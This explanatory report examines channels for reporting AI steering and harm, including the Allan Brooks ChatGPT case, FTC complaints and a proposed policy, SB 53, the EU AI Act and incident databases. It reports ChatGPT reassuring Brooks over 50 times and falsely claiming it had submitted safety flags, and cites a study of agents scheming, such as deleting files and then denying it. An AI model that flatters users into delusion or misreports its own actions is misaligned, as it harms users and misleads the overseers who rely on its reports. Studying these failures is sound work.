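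A bias in the ratings does not necessarily reach the trained model. The researchers tested a *preference model*, which predicts which answers people will prefer and supplies scores for training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers. Selecting its highest-scored answer from up to 32 per prompt did not substantially change the rate of disempowering answers. This model had not inherited the strong preference for such answers that the raw ratings might suggest, but it didn't correct the problem either.

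### Complaints about losing GPT-4o

Written complaints can also reflect what users like. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it withdrew older models, including GPT-4o, and many users objected. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in a post that people were more attached to particular models than they had been to earlier technologies, and that suddenly withdrawing models they relied on had been a mistake. Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint* (2025), filed on behalf of ChatGPT user Allan Brooks, quotes this post and also quotes Altman as saying that hundreds of millions of people had become used to ChatGPT validating certain things.

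Some of the complaints were about disrupted work rather than affection. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT-5 Rollout Disaster Ruined My Faith in AGI*, a fiercely critical account, describes professionals whose workflows broke overnight because they had built them around the old models. Their only recourse was a Reddit board and a support address that sent unhelpful replies. OpenAI eventually restored the models.

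Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026), in *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, describe a backlash from users who lost long-cultivated relationships with GPT-4o when OpenAI moved them to newer models. They compare this backlash with the distress of Replika users after the companion app removed erotic role-play in 2023.

If OpenAI had only counted complaints, withdrawing GPT-4o could have looked like a worse failure than any steering the model had done. But the complaints shouldn't be dismissed as mere preference, because losing a working process costs money, and Eom and colleagues count distress at the removal of a companion as harm that has already occurred. Companies can at least use complaint forms to ask what the user lost and what the old model did that the new one doesn't. If a user answers that GPT-4o always took their side, that is evidence about GPT-4o as well as GPT-5.

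### Report buttons, safety mailboxes and bug bounties

Report buttons work best for content that is visibly wrong, such as a threat or a sexual image. The borrower could flag the Harrow Lane answer, but a moderator who saw it alone would see a polite recommendation of a real lender. Even a button specifically for reporting manipulation may get little use, as the experiment by Poonsiriwong and colleagues showed.

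Bug bounties suit people who already know how to prove a fault. A researcher could ask an assistant about mortgages hundreds of times, changing one detail at a time, and submit convincing evidence that it favours one lender. A borrower can't be expected to do this. Dai and colleagues note that bounty programmes also typically resolve each bug separately. *Red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail, often takes place before release and uses selected participants, so it too misses most of the people who will later use the product.

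A safety mailbox is more flexible because anyone can write to it in their own words. Its value depends on whether someone compares the letters. An engineer who can't reproduce the fault the borrower describes will reasonably put the letter aside, and a second letter may go to a colleague who hasn't seen the first.

### Allan Brooks's report

In May 2025, about a week after OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic update, Brooks, a recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT to explain pi. Over the next three weeks and some 300 hours of conversation, ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting banks and governments. According to the lawsuit, he asked it for a reality check more than 50 times, and it reassured him each time.

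Brooks finally escaped with the help of Google's Gemini, though not on his first try. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026) reports that when he first described the theory to Gemini, it replied that he would be a modern-day Einstein if the theory were viable. He later asked more neutrally how likely such a discovery was, and Gemini put the odds at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Checking with a second assistant is one of the better ways for a user to detect steering, but it can fail if the question is leading.

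Brooks then told ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. It replied that "multiple critical flags have been submitted from within this session" and that people at OpenAI would review the conversation. This was false, because ChatGPT had no way to send such a report. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full transcript, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether it had added the ability since he left. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had not. Telling the assistant is a natural way for a user to complain, and a user who believes a report has already been sent has little reason to write another.

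Brooks emailed OpenAI's support desk, described a "severe psychological impact" and offered full transcripts. Tech Justice Law Project says it took several emails to reach a person, who replied that the case went beyond ordinary errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Adler, who examined the correspondence, described most of the replies as generic or misdirected, including advice on personalisation settings. He found that support staff had not escalated the case to the company's Trust & Safety team.

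The two accounts are compatible. At least one agent appears to have understood that this was a safety problem, yet Brooks's messages still went through a process designed for customer service. OpenAI may have used the report internally without telling him, but neither account suggests that it did.

Brooks's report was unusually easy to check. Adler ran OpenAI's *classifiers*, programs that label text automatically, on one of the conversations, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. They flagged 83.2% of those messages for over-validating Brooks, 85.9% for unwavering agreement and 90.9% for affirming that he was unique. The rates varied between conversations, and there are no figures for ordinary users to compare them with, so they don't show how unusual this conversation was. But they support what Brooks had observed, and OpenAI could have run the same check as soon as he sent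 the transcript. Adler told Nolan that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop".

The lawsuit also alleges that OpenAI deliberately designed ChatGPT to be addictive and deceptive. Support staff didn't need to decide whether that was true before passing on the transcript.

The timing makes this case discouraging. In April, OpenAI acted within days of many users posting screenshots. In May, after the company had promised to take qualitative warnings more seriously, one user sent a far more detailed account of a similar fault and received advice about his settings.

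OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT. It said it had since improved how the assistant responds to people in distress by directing them to professional help, strengthening safeguards on sensitive topics and encouraging breaks during long sessions. After Brooks and others sued, the company called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and was reviewing the filings (Fortune, 2025). The improvements could prevent some future cases, but the statement to Nolan did not mention the support desk. Adler's recommendations included staffing support teams adequately and making proper use of the safety tools OpenAI already had.

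OpenAI has also measured distress among users without relying on complaints. Santa Clara University quotes the company's estimate that about 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of emergencies related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 560,000 people. The estimate doesn't show how many of them ChatGPT made worse, but it does show that complaints to support probably reveal only a small part of the problem. Companies can look for other faults in the same way, as Anthropic does with Clio, a tool that groups conversations by topic without showing analysts the raw chats.

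### Companion apps and people without an account

Other users may share Brooks's difficulties with support. Eom and colleagues interviewed 20 people who had used AI companions, including Replika, Character.AI, ChatGPT and Claude, for between four months and five years. The interviewees described unsolicited sexual content, growing emotional dependence, and safety features that made them feel stigmatised. They mostly dealt with these problems themselves, for example by regulating their own use. They had no meaningful recourse from the companies, which they saw as deflecting responsibility.

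The study can't show how often companies ignore complaints. The researchers recruited volunteers from Reddit communities about AI companions, who they acknowledge are unusually reflective and articulate. Users who had received a helpful reply might also have had less to say. Still, if articulate and committed users felt they had nowhere to turn, less confident users are unlikely to have fared better.

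Some harms are also hard to report. A user can give the date of an unwanted sexual message, but dependence may develop over months without any single answer worth flagging. Eom and colleagues add that the stigma around AI companions makes it harder for users to present their distress as a legitimate harm.

Other people may notice a problem before the user does, but without access to the account they can't rate a conversation or press its report button. Brooks's brother, for example, suspected mania while Brooks still believed in the discovery. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* describes a lawsuit by a woman who alleges that OpenAI failed to act on multiple warnings about her former partner. She says he used ChatGPT for months in ways that deepened his delusions while he stalked and harassed her.

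Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* reports that, after the plaintiff sued, OpenAI said it had identified and suspended the relevant accounts. The company could presumably have done this sooner if the earlier warnings contained enough information to identify the user, but so far there is only her word that they did.

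## Complaint and incident channels outside the companies

People who have no account with an AI company, like the plaintiff in the stalking case, can still complain to a regulator or an independent organisation. Most of these channels are meant for fraud, physical harm or disasters, and few suit a complaint about subtle steering. The last column of the table shows how each scheme would apply to the Harrow Lane letter if the borrower lived where that scheme operates.

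| Channel | Who may report | What qualifies | What happens next | Would the Harrow Lane letter fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaint to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Anyone | Suspected fraud or bad business practice | The FTC stores the report for investigators but doesn't resolve individual cases | Yes, as one report among millions |
| US memo M-26-04 | Federal employees who use a language model at work | Answers that are untruthful or ideologically slanted | The agency can press the vendor to correct the fault and can end the contract if it refuses | Only if a federal employee saw the answers at work |
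| California's SB 53 | AI developers and the public | "Critical safety incidents" | A state emergency office reviews the report | No |
| Article 85 of the EU's AI Act | Any person or organisation | Grounds to think that someone has broken the Act | A regulator takes the complaint into account | Possibly, if manipulation caused significant harm |
| Serious-incident duties in the AI Act | AI companies | Death, serious harm or a breach of fundamental rights, among others | The company reports to a regulator and investigates | Very unlikely |
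| AI Incident Database | Anyone who can cite a published report | Alleged harm, or near harm, involving an AI system | Editors review and index it | Only after somebody publishes the story |
| OECD incidents monitor | Software gathers news stories | Incidents and hazards involving AI | The monitor groups and classifies the stories | Only after the press covers it |
| Human Line Project form | Affected people, and those close to them | Mental health harm linked to a chatbot | The group can share anonymised reports with researchers | No |

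### Consumer complaints to the FTC

The FTC enforces US law against unfair and deceptive business practices. Anyone can complain to it online or by phone, without giving any technical detail. Staff add each complaint to a database that other law enforcement agencies can search, and look for patterns that might justify a case.

*People Who Say They're Experiencing AI Psychosis Beg the FTC for Help* (2025) describes 200 complaints to the FTC mentioning ChatGPT, which WIRED obtained through a public records request. Most were about ordinary problems, such as not being able to work out how to cancel a subscription. A handful alleged that ChatGPT had caused or fed delusions, paranoia or a spiritual crisis. In March 2025, for example, a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous.

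The mother's allegation was specific and described dangerous advice, so it was worth checking immediately. Anyone with her son's transcripts could check whether ChatGPT gave that advice, even without knowing what caused his breakdown. She called about six weeks before the sycophantic update that led to public complaints about similar advice.

ChatGPT had been public for nearly three years when these records ended, so 200 complaints is about six a month, for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Some people went to the FTC only because they couldn't reach anyone at OpenAI. The borrower's letter would be even harder to find in the database than these complaints, because a borrower who blamed the lender would probably name Harrow Lane as the offender, and a search for the assistant's name might miss it.

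### The proposal to treat undisclosed steering as deception

On July 1, 2026, the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which some undisclosed steering would count as deception. The commissioners approved it 2-0 and gave the public until July 31 to comment. President Trump had ordered the statement the previous December, in an executive order about state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

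The proposal applies a test that the FTC has used since 1984. A company deceives consumers if its statements, omissions or actions are likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that affects their decisions. Omissions here are facts the company withholds about its product, such as a payment from Harrow Lane. An answer that leaves out a cheaper lender isn't by itself an omission in this legal sense.

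PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), an article in the marketing trade press, sets out the FTC's reasoning. AI companies advertise their products as accurate. Anthropic calls Claude "safe, accurate, and secure", and xAI calls Grok a "truth-seeking AI companion". Consumers therefore trust assistants to try their best on medical, financial and personal questions. A company that secretly trains its model to put another aim ahead of accuracy breaks the promise in its advertising. The FTC adds that over 90% of users don't check the answers, but its source is a Forbes column about Anthropic's research, which is a weak basis for a national policy.

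The proposal would most clearly cover two of the seven possible causes of the Harrow Lane recommendations, a developer's secret policy and a business customer's hidden instruction. It would not ordinarily cover a software fault, chance variation or an unintended side effect of training, even if the borrower lost just as much money. Intent therefore matters a great deal to the FTC, although users can't see it.

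The FTC's announcement focuses on ideology, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, describes the proposal as covering "ideological or other objectives". Favouring a lender in return for a secret payment would seem to qualify. Companies could avoid liability by disclosing what their models prioritise, but a disclosure in the small print would not be enough. The FTC would expect them to make clear that the model pursues objectives "different than those consumers requested or would otherwise expect".

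Disclosure might help less than the FTC hopes. In the book experiment, a warning and a label only slightly reduced the share of readers who chose a sponsored book, so a company could satisfy the disclosure rule and keep most of the sales.

#### The arguments over it

Parts of the proposal are fairly conventional. Sayyed agrees that AI products are not exempt from the law on deception, and notes that the FTC has already acted against several companies for misrepresenting what their AI could do (*Sayyed Comments FTC AI Policy Statement*, 2026). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, also sees the integrity of AI answers as a consumer protection issue, because people rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance. But in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it faults the FTC for concentrating on deliberate manipulation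 and misrepresentation by AI companies.

Three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), want the FTC to withdraw the statement. Their *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) argues that no neutral model exists for the FTC to use as a standard. A model that has only learned to predict text is of little practical use. Developers make it useful through further training, which always requires them to judge which answers to reward. A single fact in an answer can be wrong, but the groups think calling a whole language model "accurate" makes no more sense than calling a search engine's ranking accurate.

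They also argue that the First Amendment protects these decisions. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a social media platform's choices about which posts to display as protected expression. The groups apply this reasoning to training a model, and compare the proposal to a rule requiring a newspaper with an undisclosed ideological aim to change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. They warn that a future FTC could use the same power against answers about climate science or vaccines.

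The objection about neutrality is strong against a general duty to be accurate but much weaker against a hidden instruction to favour Harrow Lane, because an investigator can remove the instruction and compare the answers without deciding what a perfectly neutral assistant would say. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF accept that the FTC may pursue specific false statements that cause concrete commercial injuries. If the company had advertised that nobody could pay for its recommendations, both sides might agree that the FTC could pursue the borrower's case.

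Free Press, a media policy group, is more worried about the proposal's effect on civil rights law. In *Comments of Free Press*, Jindia, Benavidez and Wood (2026) support enforcement against false claims about what a product can do, such as DoNotPay's claim that its chatbot could replace a human lawyer. They object that the new statement would treat undisclosed departures from the government's idea of the truth as presumptively deceptive. They also consider its key terms so vague that the FTC could choose targets based on the targets' views.

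The FTC's own examples partly support this objection. In one, a company trains its model to correct what the developers see as "historical injustices" in the facts. In another, a company alters its model's answers to comply with Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination while still advertising accuracy. If a developer discovered that its assistant was sending Black borrowers to more expensive lenders and retrained it to stop without disclosing the change, Jindia and colleagues would say the developer had removed a bias, as civil rights law may require. The FTC might regard the same change as undisclosed steering. One borrower could complain about the assistant before the change and another after it, and an agency's politics could determine which complaint it investigated.

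Opposition also came from the right. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's concern about conflicting state laws and counts more than 1,800 pending AI-related bills nationwide. But its *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026) warns that the proposal could open "a real Pandora's Box" and urges the agency to stay out of "algorithmic speech policing".

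Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, criticizes the FTC for not identifying "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". The criticism is fair because the agency collects millions of consumer complaints. The request for comments invited consumers to describe their experiences, but it focused on ideological manipulation, so it was poorly suited to finding other kinds of steering.

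#### After the comments closed

The docket for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) had 40 comments by late July. At the end of August, the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, still listed the statement as a proposal with no effective date. A final policy statement wouldn't create new legal obligations. It would set out how the FTC intended to apply existing law, and PPC Land notes that no court has ruled on the claim that this law overrides Colorado's.

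Meanwhile, the FTC has used its existing powers to demand information from Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation separate from the proposal, as *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reports. The agency can use a subpoena to obtain hidden instructions and training records that a complainant can't see.

Companies may also start keeping better records. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, advises AI developers to consider whether they properly document competing objectives and steering decisions. If they follow that advice, an investigator with a complaint like the borrower's will find it easier to tell a deliberate policy from an accident.

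### Reports by federal employees

The US government has a more specific reporting scheme for the language models it buys. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) sets out the rules. It is a memo to federal agencies, M-26-04, from Russell Vought, director of the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies.

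The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to create a process for employees to report answers that violate two principles. *Truth-seeking* requires a model to be truthful and objective on factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty. *Ideological neutrality* forbids manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas". It also bars developers from intentionally building in partisan judgments unless the user asked for them or can readily see them.

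Suppose an employee of a federal housing agency asks for a comparison of mortgage lenders, and the assistant leaves out every credit union. The employee could report this under the truth-seeking principle, which doesn't depend on intent. The neutrality principle would be little help, because favouring banks over credit unions isn't obviously ideological. A member of the public who noticed the same omission on the agency's website would have no right to report it under the memo, which provides only for reports from "agency users".

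Vendors must also offer users a way to send feedback, but "a general inbox" is enough under the memo. The memo doesn't require agencies to pool their reports, publish them or answer them within a set time. If ten agencies each received one complaint about the same missing credit unions, the pattern might go unnoticed.

The scheme's main strength is that an agency can obtain information the borrower lacked. It may ask a vendor for the model's standing instructions, the results of bias tests and details of any changes a reseller made. Agencies should also write the relevant requirements into contracts so that they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The risk of losing a large federal contract gives a vendor a stronger reason to fix a fault than a letter of complaint does.

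The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. It expires in December 2027 unless the director of the budget office decides otherwise.

### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It lets members of the public, as well as AI developers, report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law defines four kinds:

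- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk";
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

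The mortgage complaint fails all four. Nobody stole the model's weights, and nobody died or was injured. Under the law, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A biased recommendation that cost each borrower $100 a month would have to affect about 833,000 borrowers for a year to cause $1 billion in losses. Even then, the harm would count only if the assistant had done one of a few things listed in the law, such as carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

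Deception looks more promising, but the law covers only deception of the developer, and only when it also increases catastrophic risk. An assistant that hid a sponsorship from millions of users on its developer's instructions would not qualify.

The public can't yet judge how well the channel has worked in its first year. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to start publishing annual, anonymised summaries in January 2027. These summaries won't show how many people complained about steering unless the office also counts the reports it rejects.

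### The European Union

The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering steering. Article 5 bans AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", or techniques that operate below a person's awareness. The ban covers such a system only if it materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025.

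The distortion can be either the aim of the technique or its effect, and a complainant needn't show that anyone meant to cause harm. The Act's preamble includes damage to financial interests among the harms, so the borrower's £90 a month, or £5,400 over a five-year mortgage deal, might count. It would be harder to show that the assistant used a manipulative technique, since a recommendation can be bad without being manipulative. A hidden instruction to disparage cheaper lenders would be much better evidence than three recommendations of Harrow Lane.

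Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to think someone has infringed the Act may complain to a *market surveillance authority*, the regulator that checks whether products comply with EU law. This right has applied since August 2, 2026. A complainant doesn't have to be a victim, so the borrower's neighbour could complain instead. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 doesn't entitle anyone to an investigation or a remedy. For an assistant such as ChatGPT, whose maker also developed the underlying model, the complaint may ultimately be a matter for the European Commission's AI Office, which has supervisory powers over such systems.

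The Act's serious-incident duties fall on companies and cover a narrower range of events, including death or serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. One overpriced mortgage is very unlikely to qualify. It could qualify if the assistant recommended expensive lenders only to people from ethnic minorities, because that might breach laws against discrimination.

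The EU's AI Act has required companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce this in August 2026. A separate reporting duty covers "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses a person's creditworthiness but probably not an assistant that only suggests lenders. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

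The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, suggests monitoring released models by gathering end-user feedback, offering anonymous reporting channels, and watching public forums and social media. It also tells signatories to help users and other outsiders report serious incidents. "Harmful manipulation" is one of the four risks that signatories must always assess, but the Code uses the term for the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or powerful decision-makers. A company could follow the Code and still set aside an individual user's complaint about a slanted answer, because the Code doesn't require it to investigate each one.

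### Incident databases

Anyone can search for past failures of AI systems in the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, but these usually need to link to a published account. Editors then group accounts of the same event. The OECD's monitor uses software to find and classify news stories.

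Both are useful for checking whether someone has already documented a fault. An investigator who received the Harrow Lane letter could search them for cases of other assistants favouring a lender. But the borrower's own complaint wouldn't appear in either unless a journalist reported on it. Published incidents also tend to have a visible victim or a striking story, so a search that finds nothing is almost no evidence that an assistant doesn't steer its users.

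The number of recorded incidents can rise because journalists write more about AI, and a popular product will appear more often because more people use it. Neither database includes the number of people or conversations exposed, so their counts don't give an incident rate.

### What 185 reports of delusion and harm contain

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe that a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them, collects accounts through an online form. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed responses to the form between August 2025 and February 2026. They started with 237 responses and removed duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail. Of the 185 left, 95 came from people describing their own experience and 90 from others, mostly relatives and partners.

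Two clinicians read each report and recorded whether it mentioned such things as delusions, job loss or a chatbot's endorsement of a false belief. They found delusions in 102 reports (55.1%), 50 of which described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme, found in 47 of the 102, was the belief that the AI was conscious. Of all the reports, 56.8% mentioned social isolation, 33.0% a relationship breakdown and 16.8% job loss. Four reports from relatives or others described a death by suicide.

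The clinicians often disagreed about what the reports said. On whether a report described delusions, they agreed 70.8% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa for delusions was 0.52, which implies chance agreement of about 39%:

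(0.708 − 0.39) ÷ (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.52

The two clinicians' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. At this rate they disagreed on about 54 reports, and Morrin settled those disagreements. Raw agreement can be even more misleading for rare events. The clinicians agreed 93.5% of the time about harm to other people, but kappa was only 0.27. Almost no reports mentioned such harm, so chance alone would have produced about 91% agreement.

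If two clinicians working from written definitions disagree this often, support agents reading a single complaint will too. Morrin and colleagues suggest that the accounts were too short to settle whether someone had been deluded. The accounts didn't always describe how firmly the person held a belief or whether the person had tested it, and more training for the readers wouldn't supply those details.

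Loss of insight, meaning that people didn't recognise their beliefs as delusional, was also 37.9 percentage points more common in reports from relatives and other observers than in people's own accounts. Someone in the middle of a delusion is poorly placed to report it, which is a good reason to accept complaints from relatives. But relatives may write mainly about the worst cases. The observers' form also asked directly whether the person had become isolated and whether they had called the AI conscious, which probably raised the number of reports that mentioned either.

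The reports can't be used to estimate how common such harm is. People found the support group because they already blamed a chatbot, and those who had a psychotic episode without blaming one had no reason to complete the form. ChatGPT accounted for 68.1% of the reports, but Morrin and colleagues point out that this may simply reflect its market share. Nearly a third of the reports mentioned an earlier psychiatric diagnosis, so some people's intensive chatbot use may have been a result of their illness rather than its cause.

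Among the 86 reports that included a start date for the harm, most of the dates fell between April and September 2025. OpenAI released its sycophantic update in April, and ChatGPT began drawing on users' past conversations the same month. This timing is a good reason to compare versions of ChatGPT, but it isn't evidence that the update caused the harm. More people were also using chatbots by then, and the form opened in August, when events from the spring and summer were fresh in people's minds.

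Morrin and colleagues call their work "preliminary signal detection", which seems right. The head of the Human Line Project is a co-author, and two other co-authors have unrelated research funding from OpenAI, but a bigger problem is that nobody can verify the accounts. The support group removed names and contact details before sharing the reports, so the researchers couldn't ask anyone for a transcript. The observers' form had a field for which chatbot the person had used, but none for the version or the conversation itself. Adding those fields would let an investigator test some of these accounts.

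### Searching public posts

Researchers can also look for complaints that people never sent to anyone. For *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched AI conversations that users had posted on the social network X for signs of *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its users or developers didn't intend. It found nearly 700 apparent cases between October 2025 and March 2026, and the monthly number rose about fivefold.

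These posts often include part of the conversation, which makes them easier to assess than most of the Human Line Project's reports. People can still fake a screenshot or leave out the instruction that produced the behaviour. More people were using AI agents by March, so the rise doesn't show that each agent had become more likely to misbehave.

The method finds only behaviour that a user thought worth posting about, such as an agent deleting files and then denying it, so it would miss most omissions.

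## Wrong causes, political motives and machine-written complaints

Many false reports of steering come from people who believe them. They misremember what was on the screen, or they describe it correctly and blame the wrong cause, sometimes one that suits their politics. Others come from campaigns, which language models have made much cheaper to run.

### Remembering a label that wasn't there

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested whether warnings make a chatbot less persuasive, but its experiment also provides a good measurement of mistaken memory. Each of 1,500 British adults gave an opinion on one of 60 policies, chatted with an OpenAI model for two to six rounds, and then gave their opinion again. The model had instructions to argue for the policy with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade anyone.

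The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. The control group saw an ordinary chat window. The second group spent at least ten seconds on a card saying that the chatbot was an AI, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. The third group's card added a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, and quoted those instructions. At the end, participants said whether they remembered seeing the label or the warning.

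| What participants said they had seen | Among those who had seen it | Among those who had not |
|---|---|---|
| The AI label | 97.8% (483 of 494) | 29.5% (150 of 509, the control group) |
| The warning about the chatbot's instructions | 79.1% (393 of 497) | 1.4% (of the 494 who saw only the label) |

Three in ten people in the control group remembered a label that nobody had shown them. They were right that they had been talking to an AI, which 98% of the group knew. Some probably assumed there had been a label, and the question may have suggested one to others.

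Hardly anyone falsely remembered the warning, which was a much stranger thing to see than the label. Dividing one column by the other shows how strong each memory is as evidence. People who had seen the label were about 3.3 times as likely to report it as people who hadn't (97.8 ÷ 29.5). For the warning, the ratio was about 56 (79.1 ÷ 1.4), but this figure is rough because only about seven people falsely remembered it.

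At the end of the survey, one in five participants who had seen the chatbot's secret instructions did not recall the warning.

Such mistakes matter for the Harrow Lane letter because whether an assistant is steering depends on what it disclosed. A borrower who writes that the app never mentioned covering only some lenders may have read the notice and forgotten it. One who writes that the app promised to search the whole market may have only assumed that it did, as they would of any comparison app. If the experiment is a guide, false memories in complaints will usually be of ordinary details that most people would expect. An odd detail is more likely to be real, but a screenshot is better evidence than any remembered detail.

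### The name ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT would not write the name "David Mayer". It stopped partway through its answer and displayed an error message, even when people tried to get the name indirectly through riddles and codes.

Many users suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the banking family, had arranged for ChatGPT to stop writing his name, which fitted old conspiracy theories about the family. Others suggested that the cause was a Chechen militant who had used the name as an alias, or a request under European privacy law. De Rothschild told the Guardian that he had not asked anyone to remove his name. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

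The users' observation was right, and anyone with an account could confirm it in seconds. As far as anyone has shown, their favourite explanation was wrong, but it was reasonable to suspect a deliberate block of some kind because ChatGPT also refused to write several other names. They included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, who had both publicly objected to false statements ChatGPT had made about them. Those names stayed blocked after "David Mayer" worked again. OpenAI had apparently kept a list of names that ChatGPT would not print, and David Mayer had ended up on it by accident, though the company did not explain how.

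These reports tend to describe a repeatable fault, then blame someone and give a motive. An investigator who types the triggering name into ChatGPT will see the fault, no matter whom the report blames.

### Toyota and the wrong pedal

The cause of an event is much harder to establish when nobody can repeat it. During the 2000s, Toyota drivers told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that their cars had sped up by themselves, often while the drivers were pressing the brake. In August 2009, a Lexus, made by Toyota, crashed near San Diego with its accelerator stuck. The crash killed an off-duty highway patrol officer and three members of his family, one of whom had phoned emergency services from the moving car. Toyota recalled millions of vehicles, Congress held hearings, and complaints rose steeply.

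NHTSA asked NASA engineers to look for an electronic cause. In February 2011, they reported finding no electronic fault that could open the throttle far enough to explain the dangerous high-speed incidents. NHTSA recognised two mechanical causes: sticking pedals and floor mats that trapped the accelerator.

Most of the complaints didn't fit either cause. They described cars that surged from a standstill or a low speed while the brakes seemed to do nothing, and NHTSA concluded that these drivers had most likely pressed the accelerator by mistake. Investigators had examined 58 vehicles whose drivers blamed sudden acceleration for a crash, and in more than half of them the data recorder showed no braking. The drivers may have been sincere, since they had felt a pedal underfoot and believed it was the brake, much as the control group in the chatbot experiment believed it had seen a label.

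NHTSA also concluded that publicity was the main reason for the number and timing of the complaints. A rise in reports caused by publicity or a campaign, rather than by more events, is called *stimulated reporting*.

An expert witness later disputed the finding about electronics. In October 2013, an Oklahoma jury heard the case of Jean Bookout, whose 2005 Camry had crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's source code for the plaintiffs, testified that memory corruption in the car's computer could shut down the task that controlled the throttle. He said the throttle could then stay open and some of the safeguards meant to catch the problem would stop working. He added that NASA had wrongly believed the memory had hardware protection against such errors.

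The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million, and Toyota settled before the jury could consider punitive damages. The company rejected Barr's theory. His evidence showed that a software fault could have caused such a crash, but nobody found a trace of one in Bookout's car. NASA had found no proof of an electronic cause, but cautioned that this did not rule one out.

So the complaints contained many probable driver errors, some trapped or sticking pedals and perhaps a few software faults. Publicity can explain the large number of complaints to NHTSA in 2010, but not the sticking pedals. In 2014, Toyota admitted misleading customers about the mats and pedals, and agreed to pay $1.2 billion to resolve a criminal charge.

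Someone investigating an AI assistant has one advantage over NHTSA, because a saved chat records exactly what the user typed and what the assistant answered. But the company holds most of the evidence about the cause, as Toyota held its source code.

### Grievances and political motives

*Motivated attribution* means choosing a cause because it fits one's politics, grievance or interest. It can involve very little observation, as in a Reddit post about a custody battle that Noshin and Sultana collected. The writer is "nearly certain" that a cousin's former partner is taking legal advice from a language model, because the man keeps losing in court, keeps spending money and thinks everyone is biased against him. The writer mentions no conversation with a model and admits that the man might not be using one. Noshin and Sultana still present the post as an example of harm from ChatGPT-induced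 delusions.

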